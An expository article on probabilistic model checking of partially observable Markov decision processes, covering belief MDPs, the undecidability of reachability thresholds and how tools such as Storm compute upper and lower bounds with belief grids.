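# Undecidability and practical tractability in the probabilistic model checking of partially observed systems

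## Partially observed decision problems and what a probabilistic model checker does with them

Probabilistic model checking is an automated method for computing how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, given a mathematical model in which both choice and chance determine what happens next. Engineers apply it to communication protocols, mobile robots, network schedulers and security mechanisms. A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes a model and a formal property, such as that a robot enters a hazardous area with probability at most 0.1. It reports either whether the property holds or the probability itself to a stated precision.

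Probabilistic model checking is mature for systems whose controller sees the whole state. Many controllers see only part of it. For example, a vehicle perceives its surroundings through imperfect sensors, and an intruder does not know the secret he is after. When part of the state is hidden, a question that an algorithm could otherwise answer efficiently becomes undecidable.

### Models and policies

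A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that sees the current state and picks an action, after which the next state is random. It has a finite set of states (one of them the initial state), a finite set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) uses the example of a robot on a small grid. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it in place with probability 0.4.

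A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only an observation O(s) of the current state s, and several states may share the same observation. States that share an observation must offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could tell them apart by their available actions. The definition also covers noisy sensors, whose readings are random, because a standard construction turns a model with random observations into an equivalent one in which each state has a fixed observation, and the new model is only polynomially larger.

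A policy is a rule that maps the history of observations and actions to the next action, or to a probability distribution over next actions. Fixing a policy removes all choice from the model, leaving a random process in which every event of interest has a definite probability. Policies differ in how much of the history they use. A memoryless policy for a POMDP uses only the current observation. A finite-state controller is always in one of a fixed, finite number of memory states, and it updates that state at every step. An unrestricted policy may use the entire history, however long it becomes.

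The reachability value of a model is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a given set of states. The safety value is the highest probability, over all policies, of avoiding a given set of states forever. Neither definition includes a deadline or a discount factor, which most AI planning software uses to give later events less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a crash at step 100 counts about 0.006 times as much as a crash now. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) object in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* that discounting therefore understates the probability of late failures and is inadequate for some safety analyses.

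### Two questions about one number

Users of a model checker ask one of two questions. The verification question is whether every policy keeps the probability of failure at or below a threshold, where the policy represents an adversary or any behaviour the designer cannot rule out. The synthesis question is whether some policy has a probability of success above a threshold. The designer wants to build this policy, so a useful answer includes the policy itself.

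For the same target states and threshold λ, the answer to the verification question is yes exactly when the reachability value V is at most λ, and the answer to the synthesis question is yes exactly when V > λ. Norman, Parker and Zou (2017), in *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems*, therefore treat the two as dual problems and approach both by proving a lower and an upper bound on V. If the upper bound is at most λ, every policy respects the threshold. If the lower bound exceeds λ, some policy breaks it. Otherwise λ lies in the gap between the bounds, and the checker has to tighten them and try again.

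The value of any policy is a lower bound on V, because the best policy does at least as well. An upper bound must hold for every policy, so searching for good policies cannot produce one. A lower bound may be enough for a designer who wants a working robot controller, but certifying that intruders almost never get in requires an upper bound.

### What goes wrong if the adversary sees everything

A simple way to avoid the difficulty is to treat the POMDP as an MDP, letting the policy see the state. This gives a valid upper bound, since extra information never hurts a policy, but the bound can be useless. Bork and colleagues give the example of Mastermind, where a player who can see the secret code wins trivially, so the bound doesn't show how hard the code is to guess. The same problem arises when analysing an intruder who is looking for a secret.

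One example of a partially observed verification problem is the NRL pump, a device from the US Naval Research Laboratory that passes messages between a low-security and a high-security network. The high side could leak a secret bit to the low side through the timing of its acknowledgements, a form of covert channel, so the pump adds random delays to obscure the timing. Norman and colleagues modelled the secret as a hidden variable and computed the highest probability with which the low side guesses it correctly. With full observation, that probability would be 1 whatever the delays, so the analysis would not show how well the pump protects the secret.

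Bork and colleagues report that assuming full observation gives a reachability value of 1 on the benchmarks Crypt 4, Crypt 6 and a model of a non-repudiation protocol, where the correct values are 0.33, 0.2 and 0.12. The first two correct values are the probabilities that a blind guess is right among three and five candidates. A checker that let the adversary see the state would therefore report that failure is certain for systems in which the adversary can do little better than guess.

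Hidden state often worsens the best achievable result by much less than this. In a maze that Norman and colleagues take from earlier work on robot learning, five cells form a row, and corridors two cells long run south from the first, third and fifth. The robot has to reach the bottom of the middle corridor from one of the other ten cells, chosen uniformly at random, and sees only the walls around it. The best policy needs 4.3 moves on average, compared with 3.9 under full observation. In the upper cell of the middle corridor, the robot sees the same two walls as in the upper cells of the side corridors, so it goes north to find out where it is and loses two moves. In the two row cells between corridors, it has to guess east or west, and the guess is wrong in one of them, which adds another two moves. Averaged over the ten starting cells, these four extra moves account for the difference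 of 0.4.

### Why memory helps

In an MDP, the current state contains everything relevant to the future, and a memoryless policy achieves the reachability value. The current observation in a POMDP can leave out some of that information. In the grid example of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two cells give the same observation, and one lies on the way to the other. A policy that always goes east on that observation never reaches the goal safely, and neither does one that always goes south. A policy that remembers only how many moves it has made can go east twice, making it more likely that the robot has reached the second cell, and then go south. This gives it a positive chance of reaching the goal safely.

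Bork and colleagues quantify the effect with a POMDP that has nine states, five observations and two actions, a and b. States s0, s5 and s6 share one observation, s1 and s2 share another, and s3 and s4 share a third. The two end states, one of which is the target, each have their own observation. A policy based on the state can reach the target with probability 1, but only by taking different actions in s5 and s6, which share an observation. The best memoryless policy based on observations always takes a and reaches the target with probability 37/64, or about 0.578.

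A little memory improves on this. If the agent takes b on the first step, and afterwards takes a on the observation that s0, s5 and s6 share and b in s1 to s4, it reaches the target with probability 23/36, about 0.639. This policy is a finite-state controller with two memory states, one for the first step and one for all later steps. It is not optimal, since some policy achieves 0.65. No policy achieves 0.7, so the reachability value lies between those two numbers. A verifier with a threshold of 0.7 should therefore accept this system, although the analysis with full observation, which yields 1, would reject it.

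### Beliefs

How should an agent use its history? Keeping the whole record is unnecessary. What matters is the belief, the probability distribution over states that follows from the agent's history. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes z. Its new belief b′ gives probability 0 to every state whose observation is not z, and to every other state s′ the probability

b′(s′) = ( Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) ) / P(z | b, a).

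The numerator is the probability of landing in s′. The denominator, P(z | b, a), is the probability of seeing z, which is the sum of the numerators for all states with observation z. The formula is Bayes' rule applied to one step of the process.

The nine-state example starts in s0, so the first belief assigns probability 1 to s0. Action a leaves the system in s0 with probability 1/5, moves it to s1 with probability 3/5 and to s2 with probability 1/5. Suppose the agent then sees the observation that s1 and s2 share. The probability of that observation is 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, and dividing the probabilities of s1 and s2 by 4/5 gives a new belief of 3/4 for s1 and 1/4 for s2. If the agent takes a again, the system moves to s3 with certainty from s1 and with probability 3/4 from s2. The probability of reaching s3 is therefore 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 3/4 = 15/16.

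The belief support is the set of states to which a belief gives positive probability. In this case, it contains s1 and s2 after the first step. A finite model has finitely many supports but infinitely many possible beliefs. The supports alone are sometimes enough to determine whether an event happens almost surely, that is, with probability 1. Checking the event's probability against a threshold such as 0.65 also requires the probabilities in the belief.

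The agent can compute its belief from its past observations and actions, so the belief is never hidden from it. A POMDP can therefore be recast as a belief MDP, a fully observed and often infinite MDP whose states are the POMDP's beliefs. Taking action a in belief b leads to one new belief for each possible observation z, with probability P(z | b, a). The belief MDP has the same reachability value as the POMDP, and a policy for it needs no memory beyond the current belief. Because this turns the problem of hidden information into an ordinary MDP, the methods checkers use for MDPs are relevant here.

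### How a checker solves a fully observed model

Three programs recur in the literature. PRISM reads models written in its own language of guarded commands. Kwiatkowska and colleagues think it is probably the most widely used checker for MDPs, and Norman and colleagues extended it to POMDPs. Storm is an open-source checker, about ten years old, with a Python interface and a reputation for speed. PAYNT is a synthesis tool that looks for finite-state controllers by inductive search over whole sets of them. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines this technique with exploration of the belief MDP.

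*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow, in which the checker first builds the model. It reads a compact description, starts from the initial state and follows every action until it finds no new states. The paper's example is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A miniature version with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500.

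The checker then simplifies the model and solves a system of equations. For reachability, let x(s) be the best probability of reaching the target from state s. Target states have x(s) = 1, states that cannot reach the target have x(s) = 0, and every other state satisfies the Bellman equation

x(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to. One can solve these equations as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The program replaces each maximum with one inequality per action, x(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), and its solution consists of the smallest values that satisfy all of them.

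Most tools mainly use value iteration, which starts with 0 for every state outside the target and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After n rounds, x(s) is the best probability of reaching the target within n steps. For example, if a robot's only route to the target is an eastward move that succeeds with probability 0.6, and it can try again after each failure, the equation x = 0.6 + 0.4x has the solution 1. Value iteration produces 0.6, 0.84, 0.936 and so on, always slightly below 1. Since a small change between rounds does not prove that the answer is close, newer variants guarantee a limit on the error. Bork and colleagues used one in Storm with a relative precision of one in a million.

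Value iteration is usually fast, but on some models, such as a long chain in which every step may return the system to the start, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. Solving the linear program takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the MDP. In November 2026 OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. However, the size that matters is that of the expanded model, which can be enormous even when its description is short. This is a problem of scale that users of model checkers know well, and a larger computer helps.

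### From an efficient algorithm to none

No computer is large enough to build an infinite belief MDP in full. Suppose the robot from the last example cannot tell whether its move east has succeeded. Its belief that it is still in the first cell has probability 0.4 after one attempt, 0.16 after two and 0.064 after three. The beliefs in this sequence never repeat, so a checker that builds the belief MDP state by state never finishes. Some POMDPs do have finite belief MDPs. Models without cycles have only finitely many reachable beliefs, though perhaps exponentially many, and the benchmarks Crypt 4 and Crypt 6 also have finite belief MDPs.

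No method can avoid the infinite construction and still work for every model. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, and *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) recalls that even whether a POMDP's reachability probability exceeds a threshold is undecidable. This question is still semi-decidable, which means that some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". Any policy that exceeds the threshold does so within some finite number of steps, so a computer can try all policies for one step, then two, then three, until it finds one. If no such policy exists, the search runs forever without proving that there is none. The verification question has the opposite answer, so finding such a policy refutes a false guarantee, but the search can never confirm a true one.

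Undecidability is a worst-case property. A problem is undecidable if every algorithm fails on at least one input, even if that input is very contrived. An undecidability proof therefore doesn't establish how often such inputs occur among the models engineers write, or whether an algorithm that fails on them does well on other inputs.

Many models appear to be far from the worst case, though size is a poor guide to which ones. Storm computed the exact value of Crypt 6, a POMDP with about 70,000 states, in under nine seconds. For a 470-state model of a robot that must refuel on its way to a target, the best bounds Bork and colleagues obtained were 0.45 and 0.58, and computing the upper bound exhausted the 32 gigabytes of memory available. On a 208-state version of the same model, Storm's lower and upper bounds met at 0.67. The puzzle is why the tools succeed so often on a problem they cannot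 solve in general, and what distinguishes the models they solve from those on which the gap between the bounds stays open.

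## What the undecidability results prove and what they leave open

A threshold question can be undecidable merely because the reachability value V may equal the threshold exactly. Suppose a checker could compute lower and upper bounds that both converge to V. If V equalled the threshold, the threshold would always lie between the bounds, and the checker would run forever. Few engineers would mind, since moving the threshold by a millionth would produce an answer.

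Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can compute V, or even approximate it, for every POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, by Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), points out a consequence of an earlier theorem by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton (1989). Even when a POMDP's value is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can determine which in every case.

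The same construction works with 1 − ε and ε in place of 2/3 and 1/3, for any positive ε, however small. An algorithm that always came within 0.49 of V would return a number above 0.505 for POMDPs with values above 0.995 and a number below 0.495 for POMDPs with values below 0.005. It would therefore separate the two cases, which no algorithm can do. Hence no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than 1/2, and a program that always prints 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

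### A policy that writes out a computation

The proof concerns probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a word letter by letter. Each letter moves it to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the letter. A word's acceptance probability is the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state after reading the whole word. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold.

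A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP in which the letters are the actions and all states share one observation. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) call this model a blind MDP in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*. The agent learns only how many steps have passed, so a deterministic policy is a word fixed in advance. Looking for a good policy therefore means looking for a word that the automaton accepts with high probability.

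Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, presents three proofs that the emptiness problem is undecidable, from 1969, 1981 and 1989. Only the 1989 proof, by Condon and Lipton using ideas of Rūsiņš Freivalds, directly gives a wide gap between the empty and nonempty cases. It starts from two-counter machines, which have a finite program and two counters that hold nonnegative integers. At each step, the machine checks which counters are zero, adds or subtracts 1 where the program requires it, and moves to another program state. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. No algorithm can determine, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts when both counters start at 0.

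A word can record a run of the machine. For each moment, it contains as many 0s as the left counter holds, as many 1s as the right counter holds, and then the program state. Suppose a machine starts in state p, adds 1 to the left counter and moves to state q, then adds 1 to both counters and halts in state h. The record is p0q001h, followed by an end marker.

The automaton must accept records of real halting runs and reject everything else. It needs only finite memory to check that the word has the right format, starts with empty counters, follows the program from state to state and ends in the halting state. But checking that the counters change correctly means comparing blocks of 0s of arbitrary length, which requires counting without limit, and a finite automaton cannot do that. A policy could therefore pass the finite-memory checks with a record in which the left counter jumps from 5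 to 17 in one step and everything else is correct.

### Catching false records with coin flips

Condon and Lipton's automaton compares two blocks, of lengths i and j, by flipping four coins. It flips a red coin twice for every letter of the first block and an orange coin twice for every letter of the second. It also flips a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter of either block. In total, it flips the red coin 2i times, the orange coin 2j times, and the blue and green coins i + j times each. It records only which coins have shown tails at least once, so it doesn't need to count the flips.

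It then reports "different" if the red or the orange coin has shown only heads while the blue and green coins have each shown tails at least once. It reports "same" if the blue or the green coin has shown only heads while the red and orange coins have each shown tails at least once. Otherwise it reports "undecided". The automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12, which takes only twelve memory values, and reports "different" at once if i − j is not a multiple of 12.

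If i = j, every coin is flipped the same number of times, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. Rote illustrates unequal blocks with i = 10 and j = 22. The red coin is flipped 20 times, and the probability that every flip is heads is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The blue and green coins are flipped 32 times each, and the probability that at least one of them shows only heads is at most 2⁻³¹, about one in two billion. "Different" is therefore at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same". The factor is always at least this large, because unequal blocks that pass the modulo-12 check differ in length by at least 12.

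The automaton runs one such comparison for each counter at each step of the record, adjusting it where the program adds or subtracts 1. At most four comparisons are in progress at any moment, so finite memory is enough. The automaton counts a vote for the record if all the comparisons come out "same", a vote against if all come out "different", and no vote otherwise. The two votes are equally likely on a true record. On a false record, at least one comparison is 2,048 times as likely to come out "different" as "same", and none is more likely to come out "same", so a vote against is at least 2,048 times as likely as a vote for.

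Votes of either kind are extremely rare, so the policy has to repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts after one vote for and rejects after ten votes against. If the machine halts, the policy can repeat the true record. There is then a 1/2¹⁰ chance (less than 0.001) that ten votes against come before the first vote for, so with enough repetitions the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every record is false, and there is at least a (2048/2049)¹⁰ chance (about 0.995) that ten votes against come before any vote for. The automaton therefore rejects with probability at least 0.99, whatever the policy writes.

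The reachability value of this POMDP is therefore above 0.99 if the machine halts and at most 0.01 if it does not. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem. Running several copies of the automaton in parallel and taking a majority vote pushes these bounds as close to 1 and 0 as desired.

### How long the successful policies are

For a machine that halts after m steps, Rote estimates that the policy needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions of the record, which is 1.3 million for m = 3 and about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for m = 10. A checker that extends its horizon step by step finds lower bounds of at most about 0.01 until it approaches that many repetitions. It would find much the same bounds for a machine that never halts.

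No computable function of the POMDP's size bounds the length of the shortest successful word. If one did, a computer could decide whether the machine halts by trying every word up to that length. For some small POMDPs, therefore, the first evidence of a high value appears only after a number of steps that nobody could have calculated beforehand.

A finite-state controller can repeat the record forever with one memory state per letter. For a ten-step run, each counter holds at most 10, and the whole record has at most 122 letters. A controller with 122 memory states therefore achieves a value of 1 − 1/1024, about 0.999, on a model where step-by-step unrolling would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to find that value. A checker can compute the value without simulating those steps by solving the controller's linear equations in exact arithmetic. But no computable function bounds the necessary memory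 either, because the record of a halting run can be arbitrarily long.

*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) notes that the undecidability results for automata on finite words carry over to POMDPs whose controllers have finite memory. Ruling out policies with infinite memory does not make these problems decidable if the number of memory states is unbounded.

### Small models that encode any computation

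The automaton in this proof can be very large, since its size depends on the machine's program. Rote needed 173 states just to compare two blocks. This proof alone therefore does not rule out that the problem is decidable for POMDPs with few states.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs a single seven-state automaton for which the emptiness problem is undecidable even though its transition probabilities are fixed and only the distribution of its starting state varies. The abstract gives the automaton five letters, but the theorem and its proof use six.

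This proof begins with the Post correspondence problem, a well-known undecidable puzzle. The input is a list of pairs of words. The question is whether one can choose a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, such that the first words joined together spell the same string as the second words joined together. Each letter of the automaton stands for one pair. Let v and w be the two strings after m pairs, written in digits, let |v| be the number of digits in v, and let 0.v and 0.w be the decimal fractions with these digits. Rote's construction gives the acceptance probability

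1/7 + (0.01^m / 14) · (10^(−2|v|) / 99 − (0.v − 0.w)²).

The last bracket is positive if v and w are equal and negative otherwise, so the acceptance probability exceeds 1/7 exactly when the sequence solves the puzzle. In the version with fixed transitions, the first pair contains the only word that varies, and Rote builds this pair into the starting distribution.

Turning the automaton into a reachability problem requires a "stop" action that leads from the accepting state to a target and from every other state to a dead end. Adding an initial state that generates the starting distribution gives a POMDP with ten states and one observation. It is much smaller than Crypt 6, which Storm solved exactly, but no algorithm can decide for every starting distribution whether the POMDP's value exceeds 1/7.

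However, the formula also shows that this model's value is easy to approximate. The value is at least 1/7, because the extra term approaches zero as m grows, and exceeds 1/7 by at most a billionth, so a program that always prints 1/7 is accurate to nine decimal places. The result for the small automaton is therefore weaker than Condon and Lipton's result for their large one, whose value no algorithm can approximate. Rote connects the two kinds of hardness with a general technique for amplifying a strict inequality into a gap between at most 1/2 and almost 1, but the technique builds a new automaton.

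*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, October 2026) proves the wide gap directly for POMDPs. For any two fractions a < b between 0 and 1, it translates a two-counter machine into a POMDP with a single observation. If the machine halts, some deterministic policy reaches the target with probability above b. If it doesn't, no policy reaches the target with probability above a. Randomising doesn't help, because an agent that receives no information and randomises is in effect choosing a sequence of actions at random. Its success probability is an average over sequences, which cannot exceed that of the best sequence.

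Limiting the number of states or observations does not make the problem easy, but undecidability requires some part of the model's description to grow without limit. Only finitely many POMDPs have ten states, seven actions and probabilities with at most three decimals, and a table of correct answers counts as an algorithm for any finite set of models, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. In Rote's ten-state model, the part that grows is the starting distribution, whose digits encode the hard problem. Condon and Lipton's construction uses the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, and the number of states grows instead. By the same reasoning, no individual model is undecidable, and an engineer with a particular model may still find a proof for it.

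### Why lower bounds converge and upper bounds need not

Let vₙ be the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps. Each vₙ is computable, because there are only finitely many ways to choose actions based on n steps of observations. The sequence never decreases, because any run that reaches the target within n steps also reaches it within n + 1. It converges to V, because each policy's probability of reaching the target within n steps approaches its probability of ever reaching it.

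No algorithm can produce, for every POMDP, a sequence of upper bounds that converges to V. If one could, we could compute the upper and lower bounds until they were less than 1/3 apart. The interval between them could not then contain both a value above 2/3 and a value below 1/3, so the algorithm would separate the two cases, contradicting Condon and Lipton's theorem.

The undecidability results still allow upper bounds that are valid on every model and tight on many. Fijalkow and colleagues observe that the bounds computed by PRISM and Storm have no general guarantee of convergence, and any such guarantee can hold only for a restricted class of models, such as the one they study. Better proof techniques cannot fully remove this limitation. If some fixed set of sound proof rules could establish V < 2/3 for every POMDP with a value below 1/3, a computer could search through all proofs while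 also computing lower bounds, and one of the two searches would always succeed. That would solve a problem known to be undecidable, so for any choice of rules, some correct upper bounds have no proof. Others are provable but very hard to prove. For example, a two-counter machine can search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and for the corresponding POMDP, proving any upper bound below 0.99 amounts to proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

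The situation is better for the safety value S. Let wₙ be the highest probability of avoiding the bad states for n steps. The value of wₙ never rises as n grows, because avoiding the bad states for n + 1 steps requires avoiding them for the first n. Each wₙ is an upper bound on S.

They also converge to S. To see why, take a best policy for each n. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Infinitely many of those also choose the same action after each possible next observation, and so on. The shared choices form one policy. Over its first k steps, it matches policies that are optimal for arbitrarily long horizons, so it avoids the bad states for those k steps with probability at least the limit of the wₙ. Since this holds for every k, the policy avoids the bad states forever with at least that probability.

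Finite-state controllers give lower bounds that get arbitrarily close to S. Each controller turns the POMDP into a finite random process whose value can be computed, so a program can try ever larger controllers while increasing n to lower wₙ, until the two bounds nearly meet. Fijalkow and colleagues list safety as an objective whose value an algorithm can approximate in every POMDP. Reaching a target is different because a policy that has not yet reached it may still do so after 10⁶⁰ steps, whereas a visit to a bad state is final. Looking ahead a finite number of steps can therefore show that a policy has failed to avoid bad states, but not that it will never reach its target.

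### What this means for verification and synthesis

The practical consequences depend on whether the policy aims to reach something or to avoid it. Suppose a verifier wants to show that no intruder can get into a system with probability above λ. The intruder's aim is reachability, so a search can refute a false guarantee, but no general method can confirm every true one. This holds even when the margin is wide, for example when the true probability is 0.01 and λ is 0.5.

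A verifier may instead worry about an adversary who tries to stop a message from ever arriving. This adversary wants to avoid the states in which the message has arrived, so the number to check is a safety value. An algorithm can confirm or refute the guarantee unless this value equals λ exactly. When the adversary has partial information, it can therefore be harder to verify that something bad never happens than that something good eventually does.

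The same division applies to controller design. If a robot must reach its charging station with probability above λ and no controller achieves this, the designer may never learn that none exists. If the robot must instead stay out of a hazardous area forever, a search can show that the requirement is too strict, because wₙ drops below λ at some finite n whenever S < λ.

All four cases become decidable when the requirement has a deadline. If it covers only the first thousand steps, for example, the values are computable, and the remaining obstacle is how much computation that takes.

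### Exact thresholds and approximation by objective

The table below separates deciding on which side of a threshold the best value lies from computing that value to any desired precision. An algorithm may be able to compute the value this way but not decide the threshold question. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as SAT, the problem of deciding whether a propositional formula can be satisfied. EXPTIME-hard problems provably take exponential time in the worst case.

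| Objective | Exact threshold question | Approximating the best value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | Possible | Latha and colleagues |
| Expected discounted reward | Undecidable for "above λ", open for "at least λ" | Possible | Latha and colleagues |
| Reaching the target almost surely | Decidable | Does not apply | Fijalkow and colleagues |
| Avoiding bad states almost surely | EXPTIME-hard, solvable in exponential time | Does not apply | Asadi and colleagues for the hardness |
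| Safety value | Undecidable | Possible | Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) and Fijalkow and colleagues |
| Reachability value | Undecidable for "above λ" and "at least λ" | Impossible with any guaranteed error below 1/2 | Madani and colleagues and Latha and colleagues |
| Reachability with a fixed number of memory states | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Possible | Standard result |

The PSPACE entry is for horizons no longer than the number of states. The undecidability of the safety threshold goes back to *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999), which also covered discounted and average rewards. For safety, converging bounds settle every case except an exact tie between the safety probability and the threshold.

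Discounting makes approximation possible because late rewards add little to the total. If a policy earns a reward of 1 on reaching the target and the discount factor is 0.95, everything after step 90 contributes less than 0.01, so a 90-step calculation gives the value to within 0.01. The exact problem of determining whether the expected reward is above λ remains undecidable. According to Latha and colleagues, it is still open whether the "at least λ" version is decidable.

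They also give an example in which discounting does not affect the answer to the exact question. It uses conditional value-at-risk, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The policy earns a reward of 1 on reaching the target, so the discounted reward is positive whenever it gets there, however late. The conditional value-at-risk is then positive exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability above 1 − α. Deciding whether any policy makes it positive is therefore a reachability problem, and it is undecidable for every discount factor. The conditional value-at-risk can still be approximated, but a reward that arrives after 10⁶⁰ steps is so small after discounting that no practical approximation distinguishes it from 0.

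The almost-sure questions are decidable because their answers don't depend on the exact probabilities in a belief. For avoidance, an algorithm can list all belief supports (at most 2^N − 1 for a model with N states). It first deletes those that contain a bad state, then repeatedly deletes any support from which every action may lead to a deleted one. If the initial support remains, the agent can stay safe forever. The algorithm takes exponential time, and the hardness result means that no algorithm avoids exponential time on every model.

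Having a reachability value of 1 is a weaker condition than reaching the target almost surely. It requires only policies that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and there may be no single policy that succeeds with probability 1. For probabilistic automata on finite words, *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* reports that the almost-sure question is PSPACE-complete, while it is undecidable whether acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1.

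Fixing the number of memory states makes the threshold question decidable because a controller then has a fixed number of parameters, which are the probabilities with which it picks actions and updates its memory. The success probability depends on these parameters through polynomial equations, and Alfred Tarski's method for the arithmetic of real numbers decides whether any choice of parameters gives a success probability above the threshold. Allowing one more memory state at a time yields lower bounds that converge to the reachability value. But even if controllers with 50 memory states do no better than those with 10, controllers with 51 might still do better.

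## Computing bounds by exploring beliefs

To get upper bounds as well as lower ones, Storm builds finite approximations of the belief MDP. It explores beliefs reachable from the initial belief, stops at some point, and uses estimates for the values of the beliefs it has not explored. Solving the finite model gives an upper bound on the reachability value V if every estimate is at least the true value, and a lower bound if every estimate is at most the true value.

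In a small example, an intruder is looking for a safe that is equally likely to be in the left or the right room. Entering the room with the safe is a success, and entering the other room ends the attempt. Before he enters, he can use a sensor that points to the correct room with probability 3/4. Each use sets off an alarm with probability 0.1, which also ends the attempt.

If the first reading points left, the intruder's belief in the left room rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A second left reading raises it to 9/10 and a third to 27/28, while two opposite readings cancel out. Since the readings can keep agreeing, the belief MDP is infinite. An intruder who could see the safe would succeed with probability 1, while one who uses the sensor once and follows the reading succeeds with probability 0.9 · 0.75 = 0.675. The remaining question is whether a checker can prove that no policy does better than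 0.675.

### Replacing beliefs with grid points

Let V(b) be the best success probability for an agent that starts with belief b. The success probability of any fixed policy is a weighted average of its success probabilities from the individual states, so it is a linear function of the belief. V(b) is the upper limit of all these linear functions, which makes it convex: its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If b is the average of some beliefs g₁, g₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, then

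V(b) ≤ w₁ · V(g₁) + w₂ · V(g₂) + …

The right-hand side is the value for an agent that is told which of the beliefs gᵢ applies, where each gᵢ is drawn with probability wᵢ. The agent's belief is still b on average, but the extra information cannot worsen the best value it can achieve.

Storm uses this inequality to make the model finite. It fixes a finite set of beliefs, called the grid. Whenever an action leads to a belief off the grid, Storm replaces that belief with a random jump to nearby grid points, with probabilities chosen so that the points average to the original belief. The result is a finite MDP whose value is an upper bound on V.

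The coarsest possible grid contains only beliefs that are certain of one state. The agent then learns the state after every step, which is just the fully observed MDP, and the bound for the intruder is 1. Now add the even belief of 1/2 to the grid. A reading that points left produces belief 3/4, which lies halfway between 1/2 and certainty, so each of these two grid points gets weight 1/2. Let u be the value of the even belief in the new MDP. Entering a room at once gives only 0.5, so using the sensor is better, and

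u = 0.9 · (½ · 1 + ½ · u), which gives u ≈ 0.818.

The bound is still too high because half of the readings now reveal the room for certain. Adding the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 removes this error, because the first reading now leads exactly to a grid point. At belief 3/4, entering the favoured room succeeds with probability 0.75. A second reading agrees with the first with probability 5/8 and leads to belief 9/10, which the grid splits into certainty with weight 0.6 and belief 3/4 with weight 0.4. With probability 3/8 it disagrees and takes the intruder back to the even belief, whose value is 0.9 · 0.75 = 0.675. The second reading is therefore worth

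0.9 · (5/8 · (0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.75) + 3/8 · 0.675) ≈ 0.734,

which is less than 0.75. It is better to enter after one reading, and the upper bound on V is 0.675. Five grid points have settled a model with infinitely many beliefs, and a verifier with a threshold of 0.7 can accept it.

When more than two states share an observation, finding the weights means solving a small system of linear equations. In the nine-state example of Bork and colleagues, one reachable belief gives probability 1/2 to s0, 1/6 to s5 and 1/3 to s6. Suppose the nearby grid points are certainty of s0, certainty of s5, and a belief with 1/4 on s5 and 3/4 on s6. Only the last gives s6 any probability, so its weight must be (1/3) / (3/4) = 4/9. It also contributes 1/9 of the 1/6 needed for s5, so certainty of s5 gets weight 1/18, and certainty of s0 gets weight 1/2.

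A grid of resolution η contains all beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/η. The number of grid points grows quickly. For ten states with the same observation and η = 12, there are 293,930. Storm saves memory by generating only the points it reaches from the initial belief.

### Cutting off the exploration

Storm can also stop at a belief without exploring what follows. For an upper bound, it could assume that the target is reached immediately, but the fully observed MDP usually provides a better estimate. If V_MDP(s) is the best success probability from state s for an agent that sees the state, then

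V(b) ≤ Σₛ b(s) · V_MDP(s).

Storm computes the values V_MDP(s) once, which takes little computation. At a cut-off belief, it adds a transition to the target with the probability on the right-hand side and a transition to a dead end with the remaining probability.

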